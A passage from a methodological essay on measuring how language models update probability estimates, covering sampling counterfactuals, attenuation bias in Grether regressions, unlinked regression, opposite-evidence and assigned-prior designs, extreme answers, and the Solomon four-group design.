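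Commercial providers offer only a weak version of this. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes outputs with a fixed seed as "(mostly) deterministic" when all other parameters, including the prompt, are the same, but a prior prompt and a posterior prompt differ by design. Microsoft says in its documentation of the same feature that some variability is "not uncommon" even for identical requests.

A researcher who runs the model herself can control the random numbers used to sample tokens. Chatzi and colleagues do this with the *Gumbel-Max* method. At each step, the software draws a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution for each token, adds it to the logarithm of that token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigned it. The researchers save the state of the random number generator at each step,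 change something in the text, and run the model again with the same random numbers. They call the result a *counterfactual*, the text the model would have produced if the earlier text had been different but the random numbers had been the same.

Applied to the vaccine, the method would pair a run's answer of "50%" with the answer that run would have given if the panel's verdict had been in its prompt. But the second answer depends on how the software turns random numbers into tokens, and sampling procedures that produce the same probabilities can give different counterfactual answers. Chatzi and colleagues say that the counterfactual can't be determined until someone chooses a procedure. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*. They justify their choice of Gumbel noise mainly by precedent, since researchers have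 long used a related model of human decisions.

The choice of sampling method can determine the entire correlation between the prior and the posterior. A common alternative to the Gumbel-Max method is to draw one random number between 0 and 1, go down a list of tokens adding up their probabilities, and pick the token that brings the total above that number. Suppose a model's prior is equally likely to be 40% or 60%, and its posterior is equally likely to be 65% or 80%. The table shows which answers each method pairs when both runs use the same random numbers.

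| Sampling method | Pairs it produces | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One random number, tokens listed as 40, 60, 65, 80 | 40 with 65, 60 with 80 | +1 |
| One random number, tokens listed as 40, 60, 80, 65 | 40 with 80, 60 with 65 | -1 |
| Gumbel-Max, a separate random number for each token | All four combinations, equally often | 0 |

The Gumbel-Max correlation is zero because the prior depends only on the random numbers for "40" and "60", and the posterior only on those for "65" and "80". When the possible answers overlap, the shared tokens link the two runs. If "60" is sampled in the first run and its probability relative to each other answer is no lower in the second, the same random numbers will produce "60" again. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that such counterfactuals always raise the probability of the token sampled in the first run. The posteriors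 would then resemble the priors they are paired with, and a researcher could mistake this for consistency pressure, even though no prior was in the context when the posteriors were sampled.

A given server runs one particular sampling method, which determines what it would have produced with the same random numbers, but this is a fact about the sampling software. A provider could replace the sampler without changing the probability of any answer, and the correlation between "paired" reports might go from +1 to -1.

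Shared random numbers also become less useful for pairing once the texts diverge. When Chatzi and colleagues changed a captain's name from Lyra to Maeve in the first sentence of a story, the new version began like the old one and then took a different course. A panel's verdict is a larger change than a new name. If the model reasons before it answers, its number may be the 80th token in one run and the 120th in the other. The random numbers used to sample the answer in the first run would then be used to sample an ordinary word in the second.

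Sharing noise is useful for comparing averages. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) gave different models the same random numbers to compare their scores on standard tests. This changes which outputs are paired but not each model's own distribution of outputs. If the scores tend to rise and fall together, their difference varies less, and the team needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions. Sharing noise could also make an estimate of the average update more precise. In the table's example, the average rises from 50% to 72.5% under all three methods, but the individual changes are 25 and 20 points under the first and 40 and 5 under the second.

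### What two separate sets of answers determine

Suppose the model's three priors for one item have log-odds of -1, 0 and 1, and its three posteriors have log-odds of 0, 1 and 2. If the researcher pairs them in order from lowest to highest, the points lie on a line with a slope of +1. If she reverses the order of the posteriors, the slope is -1. The other four possible pairings give fitted slopes of 0.5 or -0.5, and the average over all six is zero.

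The average log-odds rises by 1 however the priors and posteriors are matched, and the spread within each set also stays the same. But the individual changes depend on the matching. In the first matching, every change is +1. In the second, the changes are +3, +1 and -1, so a researcher could report that a third of the model's updates went in the wrong direction.

In the second matching, the prior of 73% appears to fall to 50% after favourable news, but no run of the model made that change. The model gave the 73% in a context without the verdict, and it gave the 50% in a separate context that did not include the 73%.

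### Why single draws look like base-rate neglect

A Grether regression runs across many items, and the item labels prevent the worst mismatches between priors and posteriors. But using only one draw of the prior for each item still produces the wrong prior coefficient.

Let m be the average prior log-odds that repeated sampling would give for an item, and let V be the variance of m across items. A single draw is m plus sampling noise e, which has variance s². The posterior comes from another context with its own noise e′:

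L0 = m + e

L1 = b·m + c·λ + e′

Assume that the evidence is no stronger or weaker, on average, for items with high priors. The regression then estimates the prior coefficient as the covariance of L0 and L1 (the extent to which they vary together) divided by the variance of L0. Because e and e′ are unrelated, only m contributes to the covariance, which is b·V. Both m and e contribute to the variance of L0, which is V + s². The estimate therefore tends to

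b·V/(V + s²)

With V = 1, s² = 0.5 and b = 1, the expected estimate of the prior's weight is 0.67, so a researcher would report base-rate neglect in a model that gives its average prior full weight. Statisticians call this shrinkage *attenuation*. Adding items only brings the estimate closer to 0.67. Noise in the posteriors makes the estimate less precise but doesn't shift it.

Sampling noise of this size means that an item with an average prior of 50% typically gets answers between 33% and 67%. The invented vaccine model's answers vary less, with a variance of only about 0.05 in log-odds, so its estimated coefficient would be 0.95 with V = 1. But if the researcher picks items whose priors all lie near 50%, as she might to avoid the ends of the scale, V could be as low as 0.1. The same model's estimated coefficient would then be 0.66.

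A prompt offset that differs from item to item adds to s², as sampling noise does. At temperature zero, the gap between the most likely answer and the average answer also adds to s². Averaging repeated draws reduces only the sampling noise.

Collecting many draws and matching them one to one doesn't help. If the researcher has 100 priors and 100 posteriors for each item and pairs them at random, she gets 100 times as many rows and the same coefficient. Other ways of matching give different coefficients. The table assumes that V = 1, that s² = 0.5, and that the posteriors scatter around their average in the same way as the priors.

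| Matching within each item | Estimate if b = 1 | Estimate if b = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Lowest prior with lowest posterior | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Lowest prior with highest posterior | 0.33 | 0.13 |

All three estimates in a column come from the same answers. Matching by rank overestimates a true coefficient of 0.7, so its apparent correction of the attenuation when b is 1 is a coincidence. The matching adds a perfect correlation between the two kinds of noise, which the formula includes in its estimate of the prior's influence.

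### Matching by rank and unlinked regression

Matching by rank assumes that a run with an unusually high prior would also have produced an unusually high posterior. This is often plausible for people, since an optimist is likely to be optimistic both times. But when each answer is sampled in a fresh context, no run produces both a prior and a posterior.

Statisticians have worked out when the assumption is justified. In *Uncoupled isotonic regression via minimum Wasserstein deconvolution*, Rigollet and Weed (2018) study how to recover a curve that never falls when its x values and y values are in two unordered lists, such as wage records from a government agency and house prices from a bank. Sorting both lists recovers the curve exactly if there is no noise, but fails if there is noise, however long the lists are. They show that a better method can still find the curve if the distribution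 of the noise is known.

*Unlinked Monotone Regression* (Balabdaoui, Doss and Durot, 2020) shows with a simple example why the noise distribution must be known. Let x be normally distributed with variance 1. If y is 2x plus normal noise of variance 1, its variance is 5. If y is x plus normal noise of variance 4, its variance is also 5, so the separate lists of x and y values look the same in both cases. In belief updating, a model with a coefficient of 2 on its prior would therefore be indistinguishable from a noisier model with a coefficient of 1. Rigollet and Weed point out that if the noise is completely unknown, even a flat line fits, because all the variation in y could be noise.

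This obstacle is smaller with language models, because a researcher can ask for the posterior repeatedly and measure its noise. Balabdaoui and colleagues describe one way to do this. Half the difference between two responses has the same distribution as the noise in their average, if the noise is symmetric around zero.

If she applied the method to the draws for a single item, however, she would see from the repeated posteriors that all of their variation is noise, and the best curve would be a flat line. The flat line is correct for separate contexts, because whether one run gave a prior of 45% or 60% has no effect on an answer in another context.

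Priors and posteriors are related across items, but dropping the item labels would make that relationship much harder to estimate. The fitted curve would have to give higher posteriors to items with higher priors, and evidence often reverses their order. In the earlier example, vaccine A starts at 60% and vaccine B at 40%, but an unfavourable verdict on A and a favourable one on B leave A below B. Unlinked methods, which do not use the pairing, also need far more data. In a simulation by Balabdaoui and colleagues with 1,000 points, a straight-line relationship and normal noise, the mean squared error was 0.29 without the pairing and 0.03 with it. For curves in general, Rigollet and Weed prove that the error shrinks in proportion to ln(ln n)/ln n, where n is the number of points. Going from a thousand points to a million cuts the error by only about a third, compared with about nine tenths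 for paired data.

The problem is worse for the Grether regression because it has two predictors. *Identifiability in Unlinked Linear Regression* (Balabdaoui, Slawski and Steffani, 2025) reviews what one can learn about several coefficients when the predictors and the responses are in separate files. If L0 and λ are independent and standard normal, the data determine only b² + c². A Bayesian with b = c = 1 then looks the same as a model with b = 1.4 and c = 0.2, which almost ignores the evidence.

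If the two predictors share some other distribution, the researcher may be able to recover the sizes of the coefficients, but not which coefficient belongs to which predictor. The researcher could learn that one coefficient is 0.6 and the other is 1 without knowing whether the model neglects base rates or underreacts to evidence. If the predictors have different distributions, the researcher can sometimes recover both coefficients, but the known results require specific assumptions about those distributions.

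A researcher who has kept her records doesn't face this problem. She wrote the evidence into each posterior prompt, so she knows which λ goes with which posterior, and she knows which item each prior belongs to. She only lacks a way to pair individual prior draws with individual posterior draws, and neither b nor c depends on that pairing.

### When noisy priors create a false asymmetry

An error in the prior coefficient can bias the estimated asymmetry. If the regression estimates b as 0.67 when the true value is 1, it leaves a third of each item's average prior unexplained. The valence terms can absorb this remainder, and may absorb more of it for one kind of news than for the other.

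In a hypothetical study, every piece of evidence supports its claim equally strongly, with λ = 1. Half the claims are welcome, such as "the vaccine works", and half are unwelcome, such as "the vaccine causes a fever". The model has b = 1 and an evidence coefficient of 0.8 for both kinds. Its priors average 73% for the welcome claims and 50% for the unwelcome ones, or +1 and 0 in log-odds. With V = 1 within each group and s² = 0.5, the regression estimates c_good as 0.8 + 0.33 = 1.13 and c_bad as 0.80. The researcher therefore finds an asymmetry of 0.33 when the true asymmetry is zero. Such a gap between priors is plausible, because most models in *OptimismBench* leaned towards optimistic forecasts.

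For evidence of equal strength, scaled so that λ is +1 or -1, the general formula is

error in A = (b - estimated b) × (m_good - m_bad)

Here m_good and m_bad are the average prior log-odds for the two kinds of item, counted as positive when the prior leans the way the evidence points. The sign matters when the same claims receive both kinds of news. Suppose every vaccine in a study has an average prior near 73%, and the panel approves half of them and rejects the rest. The priors are the same in both halves, but they agree with the favourable verdicts and oppose the unfavourable ones, so m_good is +1 and m_bad is -1. The estimates become 1.13 and 0.47, and the false asymmetry doubles to 0.67. If the priors averaged 27%, it would be -0.67.

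Adding a constant to the regression would remove the error from the single-claim study, provided that the strength of the evidence varies and has the same distribution in both halves. It wouldn't help in the study with welcome and unwelcome claims, because the two kinds of item need different corrections. Balancing the items, as in the four-item design, works in both cases. It makes m_good and m_bad zero, so noise in the priors doesn't bias A, although b is still too low.

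## Estimating belief updating without pairs

A Grether regression needs one prior and one posterior per item, but each can be an average of many answers. The researcher can ask for the vaccine prior many times in fresh contexts and do the same for the posterior. She can then pair the two averages because both describe the same vaccine. She can also cancel the prior by comparing opposite pieces of evidence, compute it from the model's token probabilities, or set it herself in the prompt. These methods recover different coefficients, and the asymmetry is the hardest to estimate.

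### Averaging the answers for each item

Suppose the researcher draws k priors for each item and averages their log-odds. This divides the variance of the sampling noise by k, so the estimated prior coefficient tends to

b·V/(V + s²/k)

As before, V is the variance of the average priors across items and s² is the variance of the noise in a single answer. With V = 1, s² = 0.5 and b = 1, the estimate rises from 0.67 for one draw to 0.80 for two, 0.91 for five and 0.95 for ten.

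The number of draws she needs depends on the model. Jhang repeated every question about 20 statements. Two answers to the same prompt differed by an average of 9.6 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, but by only 2.3 for GPT-6.1 Sol. If the noise is roughly normal and the answers lie near 50%, s² is about 0.12 for Qwen3-8B and 0.007 for GPT-6.1 Sol. With b = 1 and V = 1, a single draw would then give an estimate of about 0.90 for Qwen3-8B and 0.99 for GPT-6.1 Sol. With the same b but V = 0.1, the estimate for Qwen3-8B would fall below 0.5.

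The method assumes that the k answers are independent draws from one distribution. This assumption fails if the software stores replies and reuses them for repeated requests, or if the provider changes the model partway through.

More draws per item can't replace more items, because a model's answers also depart from the Grether equation in ways specific to each item, and repeating the question doesn't average these departures out. They may arise because the model has more information about one vaccine than another. The table assumes that these departures have a variance of 0.25, that s² = 0.5 for posteriors, and that λ has a variance of 1. It ignores noise in the priors.

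| Items | Posterior draws per item | Total posterior draws | Standard error of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 0.06 |

If the researcher enters the 5,000 answers as independent rows, her software will report a standard error of about 0.012, a sixth of the correct figure. She should either use one row of averages per item or cluster the standard errors by item, which accounts for correlation among an item's rows. Jhang's analysis clusters by item, resampling whole items with all their answers.

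Averaging also doesn't remove prompt offsets. If the wording of each prior question shifts the answers by a different amount, and these shifts have a variance of 0.2 across items, the estimated coefficient in the example can't rise above 0.83, however many draws she takes.

### Using half of the priors as an instrument

The researcher can remove the remaining attenuation from sampling noise by splitting each item's prior draws at random into two halves and averaging each half:

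L0a = m + e_a

L0b = m + e_b

Here m is the item's average prior log-odds, and e_a and e_b are the noise left in each half. An ordinary regression on L0a would still give too small an estimate, because the variance in its denominator includes the variance of e_a. The covariance between the two halves provides a better denominator:

Cov(L0b, L1) / Cov(L0b, L0a) = b·V / V = b

The noise in each half is unrelated to the noise in the other half and in the posterior, so the halves share only m. L0b is an *instrument*, a variable related to the true predictor but not to the error in its measurement. When the regression includes λ, standard software makes the same calculation after adjusting for λ. The researcher can then swap the halves and average the two estimates. Correcting b also removes the false asymmetry that noisy priors create.

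In *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019) developed techniques for handling such errors in experiments and applied them to repeated surveys of Caltech students. They replicated three classic experiments and found that accounting for measurement error substantially changed the results. The approach suits language models well because a fresh context keeps the two measurements independent, whereas a person who answers the same question twice may remember the first answer.

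The estimate approaches b only as the number of items grows. Dong and Millimet (2023), in *Embrace the Noise*, point out that instrumental variables are also biased and argue that ignoring measurement error is sometimes acceptable. In a study with 20 items, V = 0.1, s² = 0.5 and ten prior draws per item, the covariance between the halves would average 0.1, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 across sets of items. Estimates that divide by 0.05 in one study and 0.15 in the next are erratic. An ordinary regression on all ten draws would be steadier, but its estimates would centre on 0.67 when b is 1. For a model as consistent as GPT-6.1 Sol, with V = 1, the ordinary regression would be off by only about 1%.

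Splitting the draws doesn't remove prompt offsets if both halves use the same wording, because the offset then appears in both. The researcher can instead word the prior question in two ways, regress a posterior in the first wording on priors in the first wording, and use priors in the second wording as the instrument. This removes any offset specific to one wording, but not one that both share.

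### Opposite evidence on the same item

Another approach is to give the model evidence for a claim in one context and evidence against it in another. Jhang's experiment used this design with everyday statements, each of which came with an image caption, a strengthening sentence, and a weakening sentence. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a nearby water-splashing festival makes rain less likely. Two locally run models received 240 caption-statement pairs, and the other 13 combinations of model and settings received 120 of those pairs.

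Let p_0 be the prior, p_S the posterior after the strengthening sentence and p_W the posterior after the weakening one. Jhang's main measure is the average movement in the marked direction:

[(p_S - p_0) + (p_0 - p_W)] / 2 = (p_S - p_W) / 2

The prior cancels, so neither noise nor an offset in it can have affected the 16.1 to 28.9 points of movement that Jhang measured.

Results for individual items were less consistent. OLMo-2 7B, another small open model, changed its answer in the wrong direction in 16% of cases and didn't change it in 29%. Some of the reversals are probably sampling noise, since two of its answers to the same prompt differed by 7.7 points on average. Some labels may also be wrong. When Jhang judged 20 other sentences without seeing their labels, 17 judgements matched the labels, two were "no effect" and one was the opposite.

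In log-odds, and with evidence of equal strength in both directions, the same subtraction gives

(L_good - L_bad) / (2·λ) = (c_good + c_bad) / 2

where λ is the strength of the favourable evidence. In the vaccine example, the posteriors of 73% and 31% give an average evidence coefficient of 0.90. Base-rate neglect doesn't matter, because b·L0 is the same in both posteriors. But the result contains no information about b, and it can't show whether c_good and c_bad differ. Jhang also makes no claim that models update too much or too little, because the annotators marked only the direction of each sentence and not its strength.

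### Probabilities read from tokens

When a model answers with a number straight away, the researcher may not have to sample. In the vaccine example, she can calculate the average prior of 52% exactly from the probabilities of "50", "60" and "45". The sampling noise s² is then zero, and each item has one prior and one posterior. This doesn't work for a model that reasons first, because the probabilities of its final numbers depend on which reasoning it sampled.

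In their test with authors' names, Imran and colleagues used token probabilities for every quantity in Bayes' rule. They calculated the probability of a phrase by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. GPT-4o wrote the material, which covers ten categories, each with at least five possible answers, 20 pieces of evidence and three conversational openings.

The *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient* is the correlation between the implied and actual changes in log-odds. Across the models tested, its correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.906. In the models listed, the actual change went in the implied direction in 64% to 76% of cases.

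A high coefficient doesn't mean a model updates by the right amount. A model that always moved 30% of the implied distance would still score a perfect 1. Imran and colleagues suggest that this difference between correlation and error may explain why an earlier study, which measured errors, found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

They tested only base models, and training a model as an assistant can change how it uses a prior. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open base models and their assistant versions whether German texts came from a human or an AI, and compared the probabilities of the two answer words. Laubrock told the models in one prompt that 20% of the texts came from an AI, and in another that 80% did. This difference should move the log-odds for any given text by ln 16, or 2.77. The base models' log-odds moved by only 6% to 51%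 of that amount, while those of most of the assistant versions moved by more than 2.77.

In the terms of the Grether regression, the base models' prior coefficients lie between 0.06 and 0.51 and most of the assistants' exceed 1. However, the log-odds of an answer word aren't necessarily on the same scale as a stated probability. Kumaran and colleagues had to divide Gemma 3 12B's token scores by 3.3 before its confidence matched its accuracy. Without that adjustment, all its log-odds would be 3.3 times as large:

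3.3·L1 = b·(3.3·L0) + (3.3·c)·λ

When both reports come from tokens, the factor cancels in b but multiplies c and the asymmetry. When the prompt states the prior in words, as in Laubrock's experiment, L0 is already on the ordinary scale, so the factor also multiplies b. Some of the assistants' coefficients above 1 could therefore reflect a stretched scale rather than too much weight on the stated share.

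Laubrock averaged over both orders of the answer options because a model's choice often depended on the order. The statistical comparisons left out conditions in which the two answer words together received less than 30% of the model's probability.

### A prior written into the prompt

Laubrock's experiment also shows how to set a prior instead of measuring it. The text stayed the same while its stated prior changed, so the effect of the evidence cancelled and only the effect of the prior remained. This method recovers b, the coefficient on the prior, whereas giving opposite evidence on one item recovers the average evidence coefficient.

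In one experiment, *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* varied the prior by setting a patient's earlier risk estimate to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% while keeping the current medical information identical. The outcomes were the need for mechanical ventilation and the need for vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The models gave valid predictions under all five priors for 4,574 patient records. If a study uses these five values equally often, V is about 2.2 and s² is zero, so the regression has no attenuation. A researcher who also varied the evidence could estimate b and c together.

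The clinical prompts presented the assigned prior as the model's own previous assessment and left the fields for supporting evidence empty. Any consistency pressure would then affect the estimate of b, as it does when the prior and posterior are elicited in the same dialogue. A researcher can avoid this by presenting the number as a fact about the world, such as "half of the vaccines that reach this stage work", although the number could still act as an anchor.

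A coefficient of 1 is also correct only if the number adds information that the rest of the prompt lacks. Suppose a nurse records a patient's blood pressure, a model uses it to estimate a 30% risk, and the next prompt contains both the blood pressure and the 30%. Giving both full weight would count the same reading twice.

Experiments that assign priors can't measure how the model updates its own beliefs. A model that gives a claim about a familiar vaccine a 90% probability may not adopt a prior of 50% stated in the prompt, and its posterior may reflect a mixture of both. Using invented vaccines reduces this problem, but the results then apply to claims the model has no previous information about.

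### How a small error in the prior reverses the asymmetry

Opposite evidence removes the prior from the average evidence coefficient because it subtracts one posterior from the other. The asymmetry depends on their sum:

L_good + L_bad = 2·b·L0 + (c_good - c_bad)·λ

The prior now appears twice, so the researcher has to subtract it twice. For b = 1 and λ = 1, this gives the earlier formula, A = L_good + L_bad - 2·L0. An error in the measured prior therefore changes A by twice the size of the error.

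The table shows the asymmetry she would calculate from the vaccine model's posteriors of 73% and 31% if the model reported a prior slightly different from the true 50%.

| Reported prior | Calculated asymmetry | Average evidence coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 48% | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| 52% | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| 55% | -0.21 | 0.90 |

If the reported prior is five points too high, a stronger response to good news looks like a stronger response to bad news. An error of about 2.4 points hides the asymmetry completely.

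Sampling noise is the easier part of this problem. With the vaccine model's noise variance of 0.05, the error in A from a single prior draw has a standard deviation of 0.45. Averaging ten draws reduces this to 0.14, and averaging over 50 such items reduces it to 0.02. But if the prior prompt raises every answer by 0.10 in log-odds, A is 0.20 too low in every item, and using more draws or items doesn't reduce that error.

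The results for seven of Jhang's 15 combinations show how large such errors would have to be. The last column gives the error in the average prior that would be enough by itself to produce the observed difference between the rises and falls. All figures are in percentage points.

| Model | Rise after strengthening sentence | Fall after weakening sentence | Error in the prior that would explain the difference |
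|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.9 | 21.3 | 2.7 too high |
| OLMo-2 7B | 14.4 | 25.6 | 5.6 too high |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.9 | 24.7 | 0.6 too low |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.8 | 17.3 | 0.3 too low |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 25.4 | 18.6 | 3.4 too low |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 26.9 | 26.4 | 0.3 too low |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 27.9 | 28.7 | 0.4 too high |

In this table, Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers shift more after supporting evidence and OLMo-2 7B's shift more after opposing evidence, but the prompts and items could explain these differences. Sampling noise probably isn't the reason, because each figure averages over 120 or 240 items. The prior prompt lacked the line that introduces the extra sentence, and that line could shift the answers by a few points whatever the sentence says. The strengthening and weakening sentences also weren't matched in strength, and a statement that starts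 at 90% has little room to rise. Even a real difference would not be the asymmetry that the vaccine study tests for, because strengthening evidence isn't the same as good news.

### Baselines that replace the prior report

The researcher can replace the prior question with one that looks like the posterior questions but contains no evidence. She might write "A panel has reviewed the trial and will publish its verdict next month. What is the chance that this vaccine works?" The answer provides a *neutral-evidence baseline*, L_neutral, and for evidence of strength 1 the asymmetry becomes

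A = L_good + L_bad - 2·L_neutral

In the earlier example of drift, a model's log-odds rose by 0.10 after any report about the vaccine, which put its posteriors at +1.00 and -0.80. If the neutral text causes the same rise, subtracting that rise once for each posterior removes the false asymmetry: 1.00 - 0.80 - 2 × 0.10 = 0.

The baseline also accounts for base-rate neglect, because a model that gives its prior too little weight will also do so in its neutral answer. With a prior of 80% and b = 0.9, subtracting the reported prior gives an asymmetry of -0.09 for a model whose true value is 0.19, while subtracting the neutral answer gives 0.19.

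Existing studies include similar baselines. Kumaran and colleagues ran trials with no advice. Without these, a researcher might have attributed GPT-4o's 15-point loss of confidence in its hidden answers to the adviser. Albertazzi and colleagues included separate terms for uninformative clues in a regression on people's log-odds, and found no evidence that such clues strengthened participants' existing beliefs about a theft.

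Neutral text is hard to write. "The panel could not agree" suggests mixed data, and even "next month" may suggest a delay. The researcher can test several versions, because a two-point difference between them changes A by about 0.16. The form of the text may also matter, as it did for people in the theft experiment. A model that starts at 80% might return to 50% after an irrelevant clue but not after a message saying that there is no new information, and the two kinds of neutral text would then give different asymmetries. Starting at 50% reduces this risk.

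A researcher may also want to know whether a model favours good news about itself, such as a forecast that it will pass a test. She can ask identically worded questions about another program and subtract the asymmetry for that program from the asymmetry for the model, much as the studies of self-image in people used a control task. Suppose the prior prompt returns 55% instead of the correct 50% in both sets of questions. If the true asymmetry is 0.19 for the model's own results and zero for the other program's, the measured values are -0.21 and -0.40, and their difference is the correct 0.19. The subtraction removes only errors common to both sets, so the two sets need similar priors and equally strong evidence. A model may also have more information about itself than about the other program, which could change its answers for reasons unrelated to whether the news is good.

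Using two strengths of evidence removes the need for both the prior and the neutral text. If one panel is right 73% of the time and a larger one 88%, λ is about 1 and 2 respectively. The asymmetric vaccine model answers 73% and 88% after favourable verdicts, and 31% and 17% after unfavourable ones. Moving from the weaker to the stronger verdict changes its answer by 0.99 in log-odds for good news and 0.80 for bad news. The difference is again 0.19, and any constant shift cancels out. This assumes that the response grows in proportion to λ. If the model's answers level off near 90% but not near 10%, this will look like a weaker response to good news.

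### Answers of 0% and 100%

All of these calculations fail when a model answers 0% or 100%, because the log-odds are infinite. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) encountered this problem on a large scale. They repeated an experiment in which people used statistics about men and women in their own probability judgements but condemned someone else for doing the same.

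In one task, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet learned that a man and a woman worked for an airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant. The models gave the probability that the man was the pilot, then gave it again after learning that one of the two had spoken to air traffic control. They also estimated what share of pilots and what share of flight attendants speak to air traffic control. The likelihood ratio is the first share divided by the second. Across 840 sessions per model, 99.0% of GPT-4o's ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite because the models put the flight attendants' share at exactly 0%.

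An infinite likelihood ratio implies a posterior of 100% whatever the prior, so a Grether regression can't use it. The models didn't always give that posterior. GPT-4o answered 95% or higher in 75.4% of sessions, and Claude did in 89.3%. Vitali and Banaji used rank-based tests, which can show that reported posteriors fall below Bayesian ones but can't estimate an evidence coefficient.

Their design also kept every earlier answer in the conversation. In a similar task about a doctor and a nurse, Claude gave a posterior of 100% in all 210 sessions in which it had estimated the likelihoods first. When it estimated them last, its median posterior was 95%. The model may have deduced the 100% from a likelihood estimate of 0% that was still visible in the conversation, so a researcher should collect likelihoods in separate contexts too.

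An answer of "0%" may mean "less than half a percent". If 80% of pilots speak to air traffic control, a true share of 0.4% for flight attendants gives λ = 5.3, and a share of 0.01% gives 9.0. The usual fix is to replace 0% and 100% with values such as 1% and 99%, but the choice of values can determine the result. Suppose a model starts at 50% and answers 100% after good news with λ = 3 and 5% after bad news with λ = -3. The asymmetry is 0.55 if the 100% is replaced with 99%, and 1.32 if it is replaced with 99.9%.

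Dropping such answers is no better, because it removes the strongest responses. In this example it would remove the answers to good news and keep the answers to bad news. Dropping items with a prior of 0% or 100% does less damage, since Bayes' rule cannot change such a prior, and the human studies that Vitali and Banaji reanalysed excluded participants with such priors. For posteriors, a researcher can use a *censored regression*, which treats "100%" as "at least 99.5%" without choosing an exact value. This still assumes a particular shape for the distribution of the exact values.

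A different response format can reduce extreme answers, but it can also reduce how far the model's estimates move. When Jhang asked OLMo-2 7B for five weighted estimates instead of one, the share of answers within five points of either end of the scale fell from 42.0% to 4.9%, and average movement fell from 20.0 points to 6.3. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share fell from 24.0% to 17.5% with no detectable loss of movement. Using moderate items is safer, because a Bayesian's posteriors stay between 14% and 86% when priors are between 30% and 70% and λ is between -1 and 1.

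Extreme answers also affect averages, especially averages of log-odds. If two draws for one item are 50% and 99%, their average probability is 74.5%, which has log-odds of 1.07. Their average log-odds is 2.30, which corresponds to 91%. If the second draw were 99.9%, averaging the probabilities would give log-odds of 1.10, while averaging the log-odds would give 3.45.

The average probability is the right summary for someone who reads one sampled forecast a day, because those forecasts average to it over time. The average log-odds fits the Grether regression better when the noise is symmetric in log-odds. Suppose a model's prior log-odds are equally likely to be -1 or 1, and its posterior log-odds are equally likely to be 1 or 3. The average log-odds rises by 2. If the researcher instead averages the probabilities and then converts to log-odds, the rise is only 1.67, and she underestimates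 c by 16%.

With an odd number of draws, the median is one of the model's actual answers, so taking log-odds before or after finding the median gives the same result. The median log-odds are infinite only if more than half of the draws are 0%, or more than half are 100%. However, like the answer at temperature zero, the median can stay the same when weak evidence moves the average, then jump when the evidence is slightly stronger.

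## An experiment that measures the effect of asking first

Averaging, opposite evidence and token probabilities all let a researcher keep a model's stated prior from influencing its posterior, but they don't show how much influence it would have had. To measure that, she can ask for the prior in only some conversations and treat whether she asked as another factor in the experiment. Educational researchers faced the same problem long before language models existed, because a test before a lesson can change what pupils learn from the lesson.

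### The Solomon four-group design

Solomon published a solution in 1949, and Campbell and Stanley describe it in detail in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963). The experimenter randomly assigns pupils to four groups. Two groups take a pretest and two don't, and one group from each pair gets the lesson. All four then take the same posttest. The table gives invented posttest scores.

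| | Lesson | No lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Pretest | 80 | 65 |
| No pretest | 70 | 60 |

The lesson adds 15 points for pupils who took the pretest and 10 for pupils who didn't. A study of the pretested groups alone would have found a gain of 15, which is too high for a school that plans to teach the lesson without the pretest. The pretest adds 5 points without any lesson, perhaps through practice. The extra 5 points that the lesson adds for pretested pupils are an interaction, which could arise if the pretest showed pupils what to listen for.

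Campbell and Stanley rate this design above the usual one, in which everybody takes a pretest. But it takes more than twice the effort of a study with no pretest, and they doubt that the extra effort is always justified, since random assignment already makes the groups comparable.

The design suits language models better than pupils. A pupil can belong to only one group, so the experimenter needs large groups to even out the differences between pupils. But the same model can answer about the same vaccine under all four conditions, each in a fresh context, which only requires more calls. The prior question serves as the pretest, the panel's verdict as the lesson, and the posterior question as the posttest. In the running example, a favourable verdict moves the model's log-odds by 0.99 when nobody has asked for a prior and by 0.75 when a prior of 50% is visible. The interaction is the difference,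 -0.24.

### What survey researchers found

Most survey experiments in political science measure an attitude only once, after the treatment, partly because researchers fear that people will stick to an answer they have already given. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared this design with repeated measurement in six studies. The results were mostly the same, and repeated measurement was much more precise. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, report that a study needs about 1,000 people with one measurement, or 200 to 600 with two, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

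Jordan and her co-authors then ran a much larger comparison, with 13,163 American adults from three survey panels. Every respondent took part in six experiments, and the researchers measured the attitude twice in four of them, chosen at random. In one experiment, some respondents learned that foreign aid takes up about 1% of the federal budget. On one panel, this raised support for foreign aid by 0.111 on a scale from 0 to 1 among respondents who reported their support only afterwards, and by 0.068 among those who had also reported it before.

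Across all 18 combinations of experiment and panel, asking first shrank the effect by 20% on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.5% to 28.5%. It also cut the standard error roughly in half. But in one combination, on the same panel, people's preference for a more distant opioid clinic was 76% larger with two measurements. If the average reduction of 20% carried over to log-odds, it would correspond to a pull of w = 0.2.

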